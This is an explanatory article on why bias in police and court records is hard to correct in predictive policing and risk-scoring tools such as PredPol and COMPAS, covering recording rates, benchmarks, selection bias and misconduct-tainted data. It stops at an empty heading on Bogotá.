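# Why bias is hard to correct in predictive models trained on crime records

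## What crime records measure and why correcting them is disputed

Police forces, courts and parole boards use statistical models to estimate where crime will occur or who will offend. Developers train these models with programs that search years of recorded incidents, arrests or convictions for the patterns that best predict the next entries. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), the term "predictive policing" came into common use in the United States in the late 2000s, and in 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to build such models. Many forces now invest in both crime hotspot forecasts and systems that assess individual offenders, according to the University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026).

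Crime records are a by-product of police work, so they depend on what officers looked for and what residents chose to report, as well as on what crime took place. Where policing or reporting differs between neighbourhoods or racial groups, the records reflect the difference, and a model trained on them reproduces it. Developers have devised many ways to correct for this, but experts disagree about whether any of them can succeed, partly because of how crime records are produced.

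### From offence to record

Police can record an offence only after they learn of it. The Office for National Statistics' 2026 user guide to crime statistics for England and Wales lists the ways this happens: a victim calls or goes online, another agency refers the matter, or officers come across it on patrol. A burglary usually becomes a *reported incident* because somebody outside the police decides to tell them. A drug sale has no victim to report it, so it usually becomes a *discovered incident*, and whether police discover it depends on where commanders send patrols and whom officers stop.

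Police staff then decide whether the incident amounts to a crime and which offence to record. Counting rules narrow these choices but differ from place to place. If an intruder breaks into a home and assaults the occupant, police in England and Wales count one crime, the more serious of the two, while police in Scotland count two. A force may later cancel a record entered in error, or one that new information shows involved no crime. Some records lead to an arrest, a charge and a conviction, each of which needs a further decision by an officer, a prosecutor or a court.

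Crimes are lost all along this path. The Office for National Statistics estimates that only 42% of the crime covered by both the national victim survey and police records reached the police in the year to March 2026. Inspectors found in 2014 that forces had recorded 80.5% of the crimes that came to their attention and should have been recorded, and only 66.9% of the violent ones. By 2025 those figures had risen to 94.8% and 93.6%. If the number of violent offences reported each year had stayed constant, better recording alone would have raised the recorded total by about 40%. The same guide warns that heavier policing of drugs or weapons in an area can raise the count there even if the underlying crime hasn't changed.

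Crimes go unrecorded more often in some communities than in others, which distorts comparisons between places. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report crimes and police tended to accept the reports. Police more often rejected complaints from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Two neighbourhoods can therefore both have too few records for different reasons, one because police reject complaints and the other because residents don't trust the police enough to make them. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, concluded that police records measure a mixture of criminality, policing strategy and relations between police and community. They added that how much of the bias comes from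 police and how much from residents is unknown and probably varies with the type of crime.

### Place-based and person-based tools

A *place-based tool* predicts where and when crime will be recorded, and commanders use it to direct patrols. PredPol, once among the largest such products in America, adapted its method from models of earthquake activity. It uses only the type, place and time of past recorded crimes to estimate the next day's crime rate for every square on a grid of the city. Police give extra attention that day to the squares with the highest estimates, called "hotspots". PredPol's founders said it raised no concerns about profiling because it used no information about individuals.

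A *person-based tool* scores a person's chance of a future arrest or conviction. The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which courts in Broward County, Florida, and elsewhere have used in bail and sentencing decisions. It became the standard test case for research on algorithmic bias after *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that it was biased against Black defendants.

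Both kinds of tool share a weakness that comes from their data more than their mathematics. No database records the *target*, which is what the user wants to know, such as where drug dealing will happen next week or whether this defendant will commit another crime. The model instead learns a *label*, a recorded outcome that stands in for the target, such as a drug incident in the police files or a new arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in the courts, two people with the same probability of re-offending may have different probabilities of re-arrest, and a tool that looks fair as a predictor of re-arrest may be unfair as a predictor of re-offence, even by the same measure of fairness. *Label bias* is error in the label that differs between groups or places.

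Researchers often have to treat the label and the target as the same thing to get started. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which compares predictive policing systems in Baltimore, lists among its limitations the assumption that the database contains all the crimes that happened, "which is untrue". Fogliato and colleagues point out that much of the work on fairness in this field relies on the same assumption.

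### The recording rate

A simple relation connects label and target for a place:

recorded crime = offences committed × recording rate

The *recording rate* is the share of committed offences that enter police records. It reflects both the victim's decision to report an offence and the officer's decision to record it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* calls the same ratio the "reporting rate" and combines the two decisions because local police forces can almost never provide the information needed to separate them.

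In a simplified example, districts A and B each have 10,000 residents, of whom 1,000 commit one drug offence each in a given year. Police record 10% of the offences in A and 20% of those in B, perhaps because B has more patrols. The records therefore show 100 offences in A and 200 in B, even though residents of both districts offend at the same rate.

A model trained on these records will rate B as twice as risky as A. If next year resembles this one, its predictions will match the records, because police will again record about 100 offences in A and 200 in B. A person-based tool whose only input was where people lived would put a resident's chance of a recorded drug offence at 1% in A and 2% in B. Those figures are accurate for the label, but the correct figure for the target is 10% in both districts. More data would not help, because ten years of records would show roughly 1,000 and 2,000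 offences, which is the same misleading proportion, and the larger numbers would only increase the model's confidence in it.

Anyone who knew the two recording rates could calculate the true number of crimes in each district by dividing 100 by 0.10 and 200 by 0.20, which gives 1,000 in both cases. But the records contain only the counts of 100 and 200, and many combinations of crime totals and recording rates would produce those same counts.

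| Situation | Offences in A | Recording rate in A | Offences in B | Recording rate in B | Records in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offending, unequal recording | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 20% | 100 and 200 |
| Unequal offending, equal recording | 1,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 10% | 100 and 200 |
| Unequal offending, with B under-recorded | 1,000 | 10% | 4,000 | 5% | 100 and 200 |

The top row shows the true situation in A and B. In the middle row, the records fairly represent the difference between the districts, so a developer who "corrected" it away would introduce an error. In the bottom row, B's problem is even larger than the records suggest, perhaps because residents have stopped calling the police, and the right correction would widen the gap. The figures 100 and 200 fit all three rows equally well.

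### The dispute over correction

In *Why big-data analysis of police activity is inherently biased*, Isaac and Dixon (2017) argued that removing the bias is not possible. They rejected the idea that a developer can make a model neutral by leaving out race and gender. Isaac had recently worked with Kristian Lum on a simulation using drug records from Oakland, California, in which PredPol's method selected Black neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white ones, even though it had no race variable. Isaac and Dixon said better mathematics would not fix this because the fault lay in how police collect and analyse data. They called for independent audits, public scrutiny of the systems and a rethink of data collection, but did not want police to give up on analytics.

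Alex Murray, the UK police lead for AI, said in February 2026 that there will be bias, and that data scientists have to clean the data, train the model and test it. A month earlier, Science and Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) had announced a national centre for the technology. In its legal news digest, Inner Temple Library summarised The Guardian's story on Murray's remarks as an admission of bias and a pledge to combat the risks (*Police AI chief admits crime-fighting tech will have bias*, 2026).

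These two statements contradict each other less than their wording suggests. Isaac and Dixon deny that anyone can remove the bias, while Murray undertook to combat its risks, and a developer could reduce those risks without removing the bias. They disagree about the stage at which the bias should be addressed. Murray's remedy is for data scientists to work on records the police have already made. Isaac and Dixon consider that too late, because the bias enters when the records are collected. It may get worse once a model starts to direct the patrols that produce the next records.

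A third view holds that the disparities in the records largely reflect real differences in offending, so a model that smoothed them away would describe the world less accurately. The most substantial evidence for this view concerns violent crime. In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics (2021) compared arrests with a national survey that asks victims to describe their attackers. For rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault, it found no statistically significant difference by race between the offenders victims described and the people police arrested. Hispanic people were an exception, accounting for 21% of arrests but 12% of the offenders in incidents that victims had reported to police. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, an American advocacy group, took the report as evidence against a general bias in arrests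 and argued, as the bureau had, that the Hispanic gap might arise because victims cannot always tell an attacker's ethnicity.

This evidence deserves weight because the victim survey does not depend on police records, but it covers only some offences. Drug possession has no victim to survey, so the survey cannot check records like those in the example of A and B. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to pursue. Even for violence, they note, matching totals do not show that every offence is equally likely to end in arrest. In their data from 16 US states, police generally arrested White offenders for robbery and assault at higher rates than Black offenders, so the distortion can also run in the opposite direction from the one critics of these tools usually have in mind.

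Worstall makes the case more generally in *To remind*, a reply to the Murray story for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. Worstall argues that a useful model has to start from society as it is, biases included, and that people can decide afterwards what to correct in their actions. The principle is hard to fault, but in the case of A and B it supports correcting the data, because each district has 1,000 offences and the records don't reflect that. It favours leaving the data alone only if the records already describe reality, which is disputed.

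### Three meanings of "impossible"

Much of the argument conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that nobody can know the true rates of offending. Surveys give national estimates of unrecorded crime, but Lum and Isaac observe that there is no representative count of local crimes to check police records against. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) go further and write that there is no reliable quantitative data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. They use this to challenge the presumption that Black people offend at significantly higher rates, but the same lack of data would also leave a claim of equal rates unproved. A good enough independent estimate would make the true rates knowable, at least for the crimes it covered.

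Fairness criteria can conflict as a matter of logic. Angwin and colleagues faulted COMPAS because its *false positive rate*, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, was higher for Black defendants than for White ones. Its defenders replied that flagged people in both groups were re-arrested at similar rates. Later work, which Fogliato and colleagues summarise, proved that an imperfect tool cannot be equal in both respects when the groups' recidivism rates differ. A complete record of every crime would not change that proof, but records can affect whether it applies. The true *base rate* of drug offending, the share of residents who offend, is 10% in both A and B, so the two criteria need not conflict when the model is judged against actual offending. They do conflict when it is judged against the records, where the base rates are 1% and 2%.

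Other critics accept that correction is feasible but argue that it does too much harm. If a fairer tool predicts less accurately, courts that rely on it will release some people who go on to commit crimes against others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the measured loss of accuracy may not be a real one. Researchers usually measure accuracy against re-arrest, so if re-arrest is itself biased, a model can get worse at predicting re-arrest while predicting crime as well as before, or even better. Suppose districts A and B have equal amounts of crime, but police record 100 offences in A and 200 in B. A forecast of 150 in each would miss both recorded totals by 50 but give the true balance between the districts, which a forecast matching the records would get wrong. Anyone who applies this argument to a real city has to show that its districts do offend equally, and police records cannot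 prove that.

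## Estimating how far the records depart from crime

Before developers can correct police records, they need to know how wrong the records are, and nobody can work that out from the records alone. Counts of 100 offences in district A and 200 in district B are equally consistent with B having twice as much crime and with both districts having the same amount but police recording twice as large a share of it in B. An audit based only on the counts will produce the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

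Neither finer detail nor extra years of records can separate the number of offences from the rate at which they are recorded. If a developer splits a city into 500 blocks, the police files supply 500 counts, but each block has its own number of offences and its own recording rate, which makes 1,000 unknowns. Statisticians call such quantities *unidentified*, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would fit more than one answer. The same problem arises in medicine. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, point out that without further assumptions nobody can distinguish a rare condition from an under-diagnosed one. Doubling the assumed number of cases and halving the assumed chance of diagnosis leaves the expected number of diagnoses unchanged.

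Some researchers offer ways to detect bias from a dataset alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) takes seven standard datasets, including one on COMPAS, deliberately damages the training portion of each and tests the resulting models on the undamaged portion. Removing members of a disadvantaged group did less harm than earlier literature had suggested. Changing the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones could do far more, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. The researchers also built measures to detect each kind of damage without outside information, and these helped to predict which datasets would yield discriminatory models. The measures may be a good way to flag a suspicious dataset. But the researchers knew which labels they had changed and could test on undamaged data, which a police force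 does not have. Even their undamaged COMPAS data covered recorded recidivism rather than all reoffending.

### What outside benchmarks can fix

Estimating how far police records depart from crime requires a *benchmark*, a measure of crime or police presence obtained independently of those records. The US National Crime Victimization Survey, which began in 1973, asks people aged 12 or older about crimes against them and whether the police found out. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, police learned of 73% of robberies that year, 69% of aggravated assaults, 40% of simple assaults, and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults.

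These reporting rates can correct a comparison between types of crime. Suppose one district has 100 robberies and another has 100 simple assaults. At the national rates, police will hear of 73 of the robberies and 40 of the assaults, and a model trained on a single count of violent crime will score the first district as almost twice as violent as the second. Dividing each count by the reporting rate for its offence brings both back to 100.

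A national rate can't correct the comparison between districts A and B. If a developer divides both counts by a rate of, say, 40%, then 100 and 200 become 250 and 500, and B still appears to have twice as much crime. Changing the ratio requires a separate rate for each district, but a national sample rarely includes enough victims in any one district to estimate one. The Office for National Statistics' estimate that 42% of comparable crime in England and Wales reached the police has the same limit. It also can't adjust for the mix of crimes, because it is an average over many offences.

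Victim surveys also measure only the first step toward a police record, which is whether the victim reports the crime. Police may still reject or downgrade that report. The surveys cover a narrow range of crimes. *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, covers nonfatal violence, burglary or trespassing, vehicle theft and other household theft, but not homicide or drug dealing. The bureau began replacing its questionnaire in January 2024 and ran the old and new versions side by side that year. New wording can change people's answers, so anyone comparing reporting rates over time has to check which version produced them.

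For drug offences, researchers need a survey that asks people what they have done themselves, because it can cover conduct that has no victim and never came to police attention. Researchers have used survey estimates of drug use in Oakland to judge what is missing from police files, as others have used reporting rates in Bogotá. But respondents may lie or forget, and people in jail or without a home are hard to sample. The survey may also measure something different from what police record. If residents of district A take drugs indoors and residents of district B take them in the street, a survey could find equal drug use in both even though B had more of the public offences that officers can see.

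Researchers can also measure police presence, using location data from officers' phones or sightings of patrol cars in dashcam footage. These data show where officers spend their time, even when they record nothing there. Patrol time strongly affects the number of incidents that officers discover, but has very little effect on the number of burglaries that residents report. The data alone can't show, however, how much the share of offences that officers discover rises with patrol hours. Suppose A has 100 records, and B has 200 records and twice as many patrol hours. If doubling the hours doubles the share discovered, A and B have equal offending. If extra hours bring diminishing returns, so that doubling them raises the share by only half, B's 200 records are equivalent to 133 at A's discovery rate, and B has a third more crime than A.

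### How uncertainty carries over

A benchmark usually gives a range, so any estimate calculated from it is also a range. Suppose a local survey puts B's recording rate between 15% and 25%. B's 200 records could then represent between 800 offences (200 ÷ 0.25) and 1,333 (200 ÷ 0.15). The upper figure is further from the central estimate of 1,000 because the same error in the rate changes the result more when the rate is low. The correction is therefore least reliable where developers need it most, in areas where police record the smallest share of crime.

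Comparisons between districts are more uncertain than totals. If A's rate lies between 8% and 12%, its 100 records mean between 833 and 1,250 offences. B could have 36% less crime than A (800 offences against 1,250) or 60% more (1,333 against 833). The survey rules out the twofold difference in the raw records, but does not show which district has more crime.

A developer who enters 1,000 crimes for each district as if it were an exact count hides the uncertainty from the people who will use the model. It would be better to run the model on values from across the range of estimates and see whether its ranking of the districts changes. If it does, the choice of where to send patrols depends on a guess about recording rates. A larger survey would narrow the range, but more years of police records would not. Any measure of the model's fairness is subject to the same uncertainty.

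### The people whom police never stopped

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that analysts can miss racial bias when they compare what happened to Black and White people after a police stop, even if they allow for the time, the place and the reason the officer gave. Police records contain far more detail about stops than any survey could collect, but they omit everyone whom officers saw and let pass. If race affects whom officers stop, the Black and White people in the records are no longer comparable, even if the people whom officers first saw were. This is a form of *selection bias*, a distortion that arises because some people are more likely than others to be in the data.

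Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 White civilians, and the two groups behave identically. In each group, 100 people commit assault, and officers stop all of them. Another 100 in each group jaywalk, and officers stop only the Black ones. Officers use force in 40% of assault stops and 10% of jaywalking stops, regardless of race. They therefore use force on 50 Black civilians and 40 White ones, and the extra ten were stopped for jaywalking, which officers ignored in White people. But the records will show force in only 25% of stops of Black civilians (50 of 200), compared with 40% of stops of White civilians (40 of 100), so an analyst might wrongly conclude that officers go easier on Black people.

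Much of what drives an officer's decision to stop someone, such as suspicion or a sense of threat, is never recorded. Without knowing the true reason for every stop, an analyst can't be sure of comparing similar cases, such as assaults with other assaults.

Knox and colleagues reworked an earlier analysis by the economist Roland Fryer, using about five million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013. Police used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in that period. Using the usual method, the researchers estimated that about 10% of those uses of force would not have happened had the person been White. The estimate rose to 39% when they corrected for selection.

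The correction depends on the share of stops of minority civilians that officers would not have made had the person been White, which the stop records do not contain. Knox and colleagues note that any share from zero to just under 100% could have produced the same records. They took 32% for Black civilians and 35% for Hispanic civilians from research that compared stops with previous arrests. A second study had found that stops of White people produced evidence of the suspected crime more often than stops of Black people (3.8% against 2.5%), which implied that at least 34% of the stops of Black people were discriminatory. The two figures for Black people are close, but both come from police data, and the true share may be higher if the previous arrests were discriminatory. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) later reported in *Corrigendum* that a coding error in one table had applied the 35% to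 Black civilians as well. Fixing it changed the estimates only slightly.

To claim that the usual method understates bias, they must also assume that officers use force no more often in discriminatory stops than in stops they would make regardless of the person's race. They find this highly plausible, since stops made regardless of race tend to involve more serious crime. But if the officers who discriminate most in their stops are also the most violent, the usual method can exaggerate bias.

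Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that selection does not invalidate every study of this kind. They describe a prosecutor who reads only the police report before deciding whether to charge someone. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. Comparing charging rates for Black and White people with matching reports can then reveal discrimination by the prosecutor, provided that a condition called *subset ignorability* holds. The condition is that, among arrested people whose recorded circumstances match, the prosecutor would charge the Black and White groups at the same rate if every report gave the same race. The condition would fail if prosecutors saw witness statements that the analyst did not, and such statements were more common in White people's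 cases.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) answered in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that the condition would hold only by accident in studies of police force. When officers discriminate in their stops, and an unrecorded factor such as suspicion affects both the stop and the force that follows, the condition holds only if separate errors cancel exactly. In the jaywalking example, officers would have to use as much force on jaywalkers as on people committing assault.

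Each side has the stronger argument in its own setting. An officer who stops someone and then uses force brings the same suspicion to both decisions, whereas the prosecutor in Gaebler and colleagues' example knows only what the report contains. But even a sound study of prosecutors is little help in judging a model trained on arrests, because prosecutors could treat everyone in the files evenly while the files still included people whom police had arrested because of their race.

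Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, proposed a way to allow for the missing people without knowing how many there were:

risk ratio among all encounters = risk ratio among stopped people × bias factor

The bias factor is the odds that a stopped person belongs to a minority, divided by the odds that a person whom police encounter does. In the jaywalking example, the ratio among stopped people is 25% ÷ 40%, or 0.625. Black people account for 200 of the 300 stops (odds of 2 to 1) and half of the encounters (odds of 1 to 1), so the bias factor is 2. Multiplying 0.625 by 2 gives 1.25, which is the ratio of 50 to 40 uses of force.

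Estimates of bias depend heavily on who the police encounter. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, minorities make up 80% of stops and 25% of encounters, which gives a bias factor of 12. If they made up 50% of encounters, the factor would be 4. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the usual method may understate the effect of race on police violence in New York by a factor of ten or more. However, they had no count of encounters, so they used population figures for a metropolitan area larger than the city and a national survey that covers stops but not cases where police see someone without stopping them.

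Knox and colleagues distrust population figures for this purpose because police often stop people who live elsewhere. They would prefer to sample passing cars from highway cameras and match the number plates to stop records, which would provide the missing count of drivers police did not stop.

### Estimating a ratio without a benchmark

Where no benchmark exists, an assumption can sometimes take its place. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, devised a method for hospital records, in which doctors correctly identify only about a quarter of cases of violence by a partner and the share varies between racial groups. The method gives up on the total number of cases. It estimates only the *relative prevalence*, which is how many times more common the condition is in one group than in another. It starts from this relation:

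chance of diagnosis = chance that a patient with these symptoms is a true case × chance that a true case in this group gets a diagnosis

The first factor depends only on symptoms, and the second depends only on the group. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 patients shows how the calculation works.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with suspicious injuries | 200 | 400 |
| Diagnoses among them | 40 (20%) | 40 (10%) |
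| Patients without such injuries | 800 | 600 |
| Diagnoses among them | 16 (2%) | 6 (1%) |
| All diagnoses | 56 | 46 |

Patients in group D get a diagnosis half as often as patients in group C with the same symptoms. If the same symptoms mean the same chance of violence in both groups, doctors must be missing a larger share of the cases in D, which makes violence look more common in C in the raw totals. Under that assumption, applying C's diagnosis rates of 20% and 2% to everyone gives 56 diagnoses in C and 92 in D, so violence is about 1.6 times as common in D. The true totals remain unknown, because doctors might be catching 40% of cases in C and 20% in D, or 80% and 40%. The ratio is the same either way, since both totals change by the same factor.

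The method assumes that every diagnosis is correct, that every true case within a group has the same chance of being diagnosed, and that a given set of symptoms implies the same chance of violence in every group.

Shanmugam and colleagues applied their method to 293,297 emergency visits at a Boston hospital and to a US national sample of 33.1 million visits from 2019. They estimated that violence was more common among patients who were unmarried, non-white or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In the corrected figures, violence became less common as income rose, in line with earlier research, while the raw diagnoses showed no consistent trend. This agreement with earlier research is encouraging but only indirect evidence that the method works, because nobody knows the true rates. To test the method directly, they simulated conditions whose prevalence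 they knew. It stayed accurate, while some rival methods gave estimates more than four times too high.

The estimate depends most on the third assumption. Shanmugam and Pierson found that the method understates the gap when the same symptoms are stronger evidence of violence in the group where violence is more common, so the estimate is still a lower bound in that case. They also suggest checking whether a model that can treat symptoms differently in each group fits the diagnoses better.

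That check would not detect one kind of failure. If patients in D really are half as likely as patients in C with the same symptoms to have suffered violence, and doctors are equally good at spotting it in both groups, every number in the table would be the same, but the raw totals would be correct.

To use the method on districts A and B, a developer would have to assume that residents with the same features, such as age and income, offend at the same rate in both. If the two populations are otherwise alike, this means assuming that the districts have equal offence rates, when the method was meant to estimate those rates. Features such as previous arrests would break the assumption, because two arrests in a heavily patrolled district may reflect fewer offences than two in a district where officers seldom go. The method also requires every positive record to be correct, but police files can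 include offences that nobody committed.

### Falsified and unlawful records

False entries distort the estimate even when a developer knows the exact recording rate. If the rate is 20% and 40 of B's 200 records are false, the other 160 represent 800 offences. A developer unaware of the false entries would divide all 200 records by 20% and estimate 1,000.

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) investigated whether records from periods of police misconduct could have reached predictive systems. Their term "dirty data" covers records produced by planted evidence, false arrests and manipulated statistics, as well as records that reflect biased policing. They identified 13 US jurisdictions, including Baltimore, Chicago, New York and New Orleans, where police had developed or used predictive systems around the time that government investigations, court rulings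 or settlements documented corrupt, biased or illegal practices. They then compared the dates and findings with public information about each system.

In nine of the 13 places, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive. Police and vendors disclosed too little for anyone to trace particular records into particular predictions, so the finding shows only that the data could have been used. The sample consists of places that had already attracted investigators, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across the country.

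Chicago provided the strongest evidence of actual use. Its Strategic Subject List scored people's risk of being a victim or offender in a shooting or homicide, and most of its variables came from arrest records. Police had used some version of the list since 2012. The US Justice Department examined police records from 2011 to 2016 and found unconstitutional conduct that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. The version of the list made public in 2017 covered 398,684 people. More than a third of them had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, yet almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. The list included 56% of all Black men under 30 in Chicago.

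A single correction factor may not be enough where policing inflates some records and reduces others, as it may have in Maricopa County, Arizona. A federal court found that sheriff's officers there had made unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers, which would inflate the records about them. The Justice Department also described a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crime, which would reduce the records of offences against the same community. Richardson and colleagues found no predictive system at the sheriff's office, but cities in the county that used such systems shared data with the office, so records produced by its misconduct could have reached those systems.

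They argue that nobody can reliably separate the good records from the bad. Police forces have little incentive to identify their own abuses for a vendor, and no method exists for spotting them as they happen, so new data may contain undocumented problems. Misconduct also keeps some crimes out of the records, and a vendor cannot adjust for those. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, had argued instead, in work they cite, that researchers should try to detect and correct the biases in police data before rejecting it.

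The objections about incentives and undocumented abuses concern how institutions behave, which can change. Richardson and colleagues found that none of the legal agreements they reviewed restricted later use of data from the unlawful period, and they recommend that future agreements do so. Investigators often specify the dates of that period, so a police force could comply with such a restriction. The objection about missing crimes is harder to answer. Even if a force deletes arrests that a court has found unlawful, it can't add the burglaries that residents stopped reporting because they no longer trusted the police.

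Vendors have tried to avoid the problem by leaving out the most suspect categories of data. PredPol excluded drug offences and traffic citations, and the makers of HunchLab, another place-based tool, preferred to predict minor disorder from the public's calls for service. Richardson and colleagues argue that callers have their own biases and that officers still decide whether a call describes a crime. They cite research on non-emergency calls in New York, where complaints about minor disorder rose most sharply in lower-income communities of colour that had seen the largest influx of white residents.

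## Choosing which records the model should predict

A developer can reduce bias without changing the records by choosing which ones the model should predict. This choice determines whose decisions the model learns to predict, such as an officer's decision to search someone for drugs or a victim's decision to report a burglary. PredPol, for example, left out drug offences.

Suppose residents of districts A and B commit drug offences equally often, but police record 100 in A and 200 in B. Each district also has 300 burglaries, and victims report all of them. A model trained on drug records will rate B twice as risky as A, and a model trained on burglaries will rate them equal. A model trained on the combined total will rate B 25% higher (500 records against 400). The burglary model avoids the bias in the drug records, but a commander can't use it to learn about drug dealing.

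| Label | Whose decisions create the record | What a developer loses by using it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug arrests | Officers, through where they patrol and whom they search | The many drug offences that officers never see |
| All arrests | Officers, and for some offences victims too | Unsolved crimes, and any way to separate an officer's initiative from a victim's complaint |
| Convictions | Officers, then prosecutors, then courts or defendants who plead guilty | Unsolved crimes, cases that prosecutors drop, and cases still waiting for a verdict |
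| Arrests for violence | Victims and witnesses who come forward, then officers | All non-violent offending, and violence that police do not solve |
| Crimes reported by victims | Victims, then the officers who accept or reject the report | Offences without a victim, crimes that victims keep to themselves, and usually the offender's name |

### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known test of a biased label is Lum and Isaac's simulation for Oakland in *To predict and serve?*. They chose drug crime because the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health offered a benchmark for it. They combined the survey answers with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid over the city.

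Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland and varied mainly with population density, while the drug arrests in police records clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two areas, with largely non-white and low-income populations, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. In outline, the algorithm scores a square like this:

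predicted crime rate = background rate + a boost for each recent crime, which fades with time

Both terms count only recorded crimes, so the simulated patrols went where arrests had been recorded. They targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. They also disproportionately targeted low-income households.

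Critics objected that the benchmark counts drug users where they live, while people may use drugs elsewhere. The pair replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum was lead statistician. They cite research that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs, and add that roughly 65% of the Oakland incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. This answers only part of the objection. A nightclub may be a long way from its customers' homes, and about a third of the incidents were not possession, so a survey of drug use is a poor guide to them. The study is good evidence that Oakland's drug records did not reflect where people used drugs, but weaker evidence about whether they reflected where street dealing took place.

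PredPol objected that its product used neither drug offences nor arrests. HRDAG replied that the Oakland data resembled the data PredPol did use, because it included drug incidents in which police arrested nobody. The evidence on drug offences is mixed. Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crimes. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with the technology site Gizmodo, examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US police agencies between 2018 and 2021. Four of the agencies had used the software to predict drug crimes. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the company advised clients against this but left the decision to them. The police chief in Piscataway, New Jersey, one of the four, did not recall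 any such advice.

The objection still holds for the other 34 agencies. The Oakland figures show what the same mathematics produces when the label depends on police discretion, and they do not estimate what PredPol did at those agencies. PredPol defended itself by saying it had chosen a better label.

### Relying on victims

MacDonald told The Markup that PredPol's predictions were unbiased because they came from crimes that victims themselves had reported. Such reports depend less on where officers go. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*. Researchers running a trial in Pittsburgh chose which offences to predict for a similar reason. Reports of those offences were less likely than others to depend on police presence,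 according to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020).

The Markup found that police departments using PredPol had set up automatic feeds that included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that data on incidents at a low-income housing complex had gone into the algorithm along with emergency calls. Police had made 121 arrests there in under three years. Many were for domestic abuse, but others were for outstanding warrants or trespassing by people the complex had banned. The software predicted 2,900 crimes at the complex over 29 months.

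Nearly every agency also merged different crimes into one prediction. Grass Valley, California, combined assaults and weapons offences with commercial burglaries and car accidents. Merging gives a model more records in which to find patterns, but it also mixes crimes that are recorded at different rates. Officers who read the map can't tell whether a square ranks highly because residents reported burglaries or because officers found weapons in searches.

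The predictions fell unevenly by race. In its separate account of the methods, The Markup (2021) reported that in 20 of the 38 jurisdictions most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area, or not at all. The same was true of most Latino residents in seven jurisdictions and most Black residents in four. But the journalists had no benchmark for crime in these places. The pattern could reflect real differences in victimisation, unequal reporting, or officers' own records in the data fed to the software. MacDonald gave the first explanation, saying that the software directed patrols to the neighbourhoods most at risk.

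The groups that are less likely to report crime also vary. The Markup reports that the Bureau of Justice Statistics has repeatedly found that white victims of violence are less likely to tell the police than Black or Latino victims. The bureau also found that people earning $50,000 or more a year reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. This would make poorer and less white areas look more dangerous than they are compared with richer, whiter ones. But Isaac cites British research in which unemployed people, people on low incomes and most non-white groups reported less. He also cites a Milwaukee study, which estimated that minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. A developer therefore has to measure reporting in the city where the model will run.

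### What unequal reporting did in Bogotá

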